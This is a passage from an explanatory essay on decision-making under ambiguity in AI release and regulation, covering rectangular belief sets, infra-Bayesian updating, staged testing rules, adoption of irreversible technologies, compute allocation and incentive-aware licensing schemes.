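The 10.4% comes from assuming that harmful models always pass the test, and the other three numbers come from assuming that they pass 30% of the time. With 15.5% in the set, the worst-case loss from releasing with safeguards is 56.4, so the developer holds back from the start and never has to change its mind.

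The drawback of this consistency is that the set must include a probability of 15.5%, which is higher than any expert gave and is possible only if two incompatible claims about the test are both true. In the urn example, the enlarged set allows the probability of red to be anything from 1/5 to 5/9, although the gambler knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. She now prefers "red or green" at the outset. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this case. They also warn against reading a rectangular set as a list of the distributions somebody thinks possible, because it reflects the person's reasoning about later choices too.

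Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the enlargement as adding "new experts" to the panel until the set is rectangular, and recommend it as a way to combine opinions without sure regret. On the 9.5% panel, one of the new experts would say 15.5%, but a developer who had to defend that figure in public could not cite a real expert who gave it. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), which also uses an enlarged set to represent later worst-case choices, examines whether the enlargement preserves the original preferences between actions whose results don't depend on the data. Here it doesn't, because the enlargement changes the better choice from safeguards to holding back.

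The enlarged set also depends on what the developer expects to learn. If the gambler were going to learn whether the ball was red rather than whether it was green, her original set would already be rectangular. A developer who replaced one planned test with another might therefore have to change its set, even though nobody had learned anything about the model.

Epstein and Schneider think rectangular sets are natural where people form beliefs one step at a time, as when an investor believes the chance of a price rise is between 45% and 55% every day, whatever happened the day before. Disagreement about a single safety test is different, because whatever makes harmful models likely to pass also makes them unlikely to fail.

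### Keeping the value of what didn't happen

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020 for AI systems that can't fully model their surroundings, keeps the original set and changes the update. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the decision maker doesn't forget them. It adds the value it expected from them to the score of each distribution. In terms of losses, an action's score after a pass is

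maximum over all P in C of [expected loss of the action in cases where the model passes + expected loss of the original plan in cases where it fails]

with every case keeping the probability it had before the test. The theory then rescales the scores, which doesn't change their order.

On the 9.5% panel, keeping to the plan after a pass scores 38.5 and switching to holding back scores 55.2, so the developer keeps to the plan. It would have calculated the same figures for the two plans before the test, so the result can't change its decision.

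But the plan was to release whatever the result, so the developer also releases the model after it *fails*. Switching to holding back would score 41.2. In the worst case for that switch, harmful models always pass, so every model that fails is harmless and holding it back only loses its benefits. The developer ignores a failed safety test because it might be a test that only harmless models fail. Few regulators would accept this, but it would take little agreement among the experts to avoid it. If they agreed that a harmful model passes at most 89% of the time, the best plan would be to release with safeguards after a pass and hold back after a fail.

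A more general complaint is that someone who has seen the model pass the test has no reason to care about losses in cases where it would have failed. A defender will answer that ignoring those losses made the developer abandon its plan.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian software for *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. In their main test, the software repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the better lever also sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian software started with an estimate of the probability that it was in a risky world, which was sometimes badly wrong, while the infra-Bayesian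 software used no such estimate.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Software | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is how much worse a decision-maker does than one who knew which world it was in. The infra-Bayesian software did far better than Bayesian software with a bad starting probability, but no better than Bayesian software with a good one. When the world was nearly always safe, its median regret was about a hundred times higher. A developer who holds back a harmless model incurs the same kind of regret.

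The experiment gives more evidence about the worst-case rule than about the update. Aryal and colleagues didn't compare their software with a version that updates each distribution separately. Their test problems also don't involve sequences of dependent decisions, where the two methods should differ most. They list such problems as future work.

### Testing as a condition of release

A developer may sincerely believe its model is safer than everyone else thinks, which also makes the regulator's job harder. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this case with a single prior for society and a single, more optimistic prior for the developer. Releasing the model to some people in the first of two periods may reveal how harmful it is, and the regulator can withdraw it before the second.

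Economists would normally suggest a tax equal to the damage, which works if the developer and regulator have the same beliefs. But an optimistic developer expects a smaller bill than the regulator does, or no bill if it is certain the model is harmless, so it releases too much. The regulator could instead tax *expected* damage and adjust the tax for the developer's optimism. It would then have to know what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is.

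Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages:

1. If society's expected harm is low enough, the regulator approves full release. Otherwise it requires a test and limits the number of users.
2. After the test, the regulator approves the model for everyone or orders its withdrawal.

Neither stage depends on the developer's beliefs. Since developers in the model are never more pessimistic than society, they always test on as many users as the limit allows. The rule also works when damages exceed what the developer can pay, whereas a tax on realised damage fails in that case. Financial regulators already do something similar. The UK's regulator began letting firms try new products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 others have followed.

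The best size for the test is

number of test users = κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the population, and κ is the number of test users needed to guarantee an informative result. A smaller test is informative with probability (test users ÷ κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Λ is the expected benefit per person of deciding with the information, divided by the expected net harm from each test user. If N = 1,000,000, κ = 100,000, α = 0.5 and Λ = 0.1, the regulator should allow 25,000 test users. If Λ is 0.05 instead, it should allow only 6,250.

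Society's single prior determines Λ, so each of the five experts on the release panel would recommend a different test. A regulator with an ambiguity set could instead compare the worst cases of whole plans. With the original panel and the agreed test, testing first has a worst case of 34.6, against 40 for holding back. With the disputed test, releasing with safeguards after a pass and holding back after a fail has a worst case of 72.4, which is worse than always holding back, so the regulator would refuse the release outright. A regulator who follows the worst-case rule therefore gains little from staged testing unless the experts roughly agree on what the test can detect.

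The model also assumes that withdrawal ends the harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, but a developer can't recall an AI model once people have downloaded it.

### Waiting to learn, or adopting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) centres on irreversibility. In its model, a new technology such as generative AI speeds up economic growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Everyone shares a single prior for the disaster, and each year without one makes it less likely that there will ever be one, which Acemoglu and Lensman call "no news is good news". The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Under reasonable conditions, it is best to speed up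 adoption only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Precisely, if a disaster is on its way and would arrive at a rate λ per year, then

odds of a disaster after t quiet years = original odds × e^(−λt)

Starting from expert 5's 20%, with λ = 0.1, the probability falls to 10% after about eight years. This result depends heavily on λ, which the model treats as known. If λ is 0.01, the same fall takes 81 years. If experts disagreed about λ and a regulator updated each distribution separately, the lowest plausible λ would keep the top of the range high for decades. There is no dilation here, since a quiet year never makes a disaster more likely.

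Surprisingly, faster growth in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Damage in the model is proportional to the technology's productivity, so faster growth makes an irreversible disaster worse, while a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Suppose the new technology is already twice as productive as the old one, the old one grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 5%, the probability of a disaster is 20%, λ is 0.1, and half the adopting sectors would be stuck with the new technology after a disaster. If the new technology grows by 3% a year, a planner should adopt it in sectors where a disaster would do damage of up to 1.67 times its output. If it grows by 4%, that limit falls to 1.33 times.

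Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes tailored to each sector would fix this. If those aren't feasible, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may help to ban the technology in the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk is lower.

For simplicity, they assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt AI. Gans (2025) disputes this assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, which also uses a single prior. If people discover harms only by using AI, waiting teaches them nothing, and faster adoption brings the benefits sooner while also revealing the harms sooner. The argument is stronger when adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of the paper, gives misinformation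 and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

The two sides mostly disagree about what kind of harm to expect. If the speed of learning is proportional to the number of users, a pilot with 1% of them would take about 800 years to produce the evidence that full adoption produces in eight, which is a problem for very cautious pilots. But if the first evidence of harm would be a catastrophe, learning by doing would reveal the harm only by causing it. Gans's case seems right for slow, reversible harms, and Acemoglu and Lensman's for irreversible ones. A developer who releases a downloadable model to everyone should worry more about irreversible harms.

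### Rules that a regulator can promise in advance

Two models from 2026 replace the single prior with an unweighted list of possibilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers a regulator who must commit to a rule for dividing computing power before knowing how well safety research works. It describes 13 versions of the safety technology, which differ in productivity and in their side effects on AI capabilities. The regulator chooses by minimax regret, with regret measured as extra probability of catastrophe.

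*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules across ten versions of the technology. Minimum shares of computing power for safety research reduce the probability of catastrophe by between 15 and 71 percentage points, and a pause combined with safety research reduces it by between 21 and 68. A regulator who wants the largest *guaranteed* reduction would choose the pause, even though the minimum shares could achieve slightly more. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research is half as productive as the main estimate, no rule can guarantee both that risk stays within the maximum and that the deadline is met in the model's scenario. Fixing the shares of computing power guarantees the dates but leaves the risk uncertain.

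### Licences and the shape of the forbidden set

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), each distribution in the credal set describes how a model that breaks the rules would perform on the regulator's tests, rather than anybody's beliefs about harm. The regulator can't see inside the models, and one that breaks the rules may pass a finite test by luck.

Singh and colleagues propose to make companies bet on their own compliance. A company pays a fee C to enter the market and chooses a *licence*, which sets the most it can earn for each possible test result, up to a cap R. The regulator offers only licences for which

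maximum over all P in the forbidden set of the expected earnings under P ≤ C

If a forbidden model can earn no more than the fee on average, a company that breaks the rules can't expect to profit, so it stays out. The most such a model can earn on average is an upper expectation, calculated for earnings instead of losses. Suppose the fee is 15 and the licence's value is capped at 250. The regulator could offer a licence worth 250 to any company whose model passes a test that forbidden models pass at most 6% of the time. A forbidden model would earn at most 15 on average, while a compliant one that passed half the time would earn 125.

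By the main theorem, such a scheme can keep out every company that breaks the rules, while still making entry worthwhile for every company that complies, if and only if the forbidden set is closed and convex, i.e. a credal set. To see why the set must be convex, suppose a company switches at random between two forbidden models. Its expected earnings are an average of what the two would earn. Neither model can earn more than the fee on average, so the mixture can't either. A regulator who counts the mixture as compliant must therefore either drive it out of the market or let one of the forbidden models in.

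Checklists easily run into this problem. Suppose a model's error rate must be at most 10% for each of two groups of people. A model with error rates of 4% and 14% is forbidden, and so is one with 14% and 4%, but a company that uses each half the time has an error rate of 9% for both groups. Singh and colleagues see this as a way around the rules, since neither model has improved. One could also say that both groups now get the error rate the rule requires. The regulator has to decide whether mixtures count as compliance. To be safe, it can forbid the whole convex hull of the forbidden models, but that would also shut out some companies that comply.

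In a simulation, a regulator with a list of three forbidden distributions gave a profitable licence to a company that mixed them equally, because the mixture wasn't on the list. A regulator that forbade their convex hull, which includes every mixture of the three, did not. In another experiment, on classifying photographs of birds, earnings from a model that relied less on the background rose to the cap of 250, while a model that relied on it never earned back its fee of 15.

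This approach suits faults that show up often enough to measure, such as unfair error rates. It would be much harder to write a licence for a catastrophe that no test has ever produced. The approach also relies on companies knowing how their own models will perform. A company that wrongly believes its model complies will pay the fee and enter the market. Guerreiro and colleagues' limits on users are meant to restrain this kind of optimistic developer.
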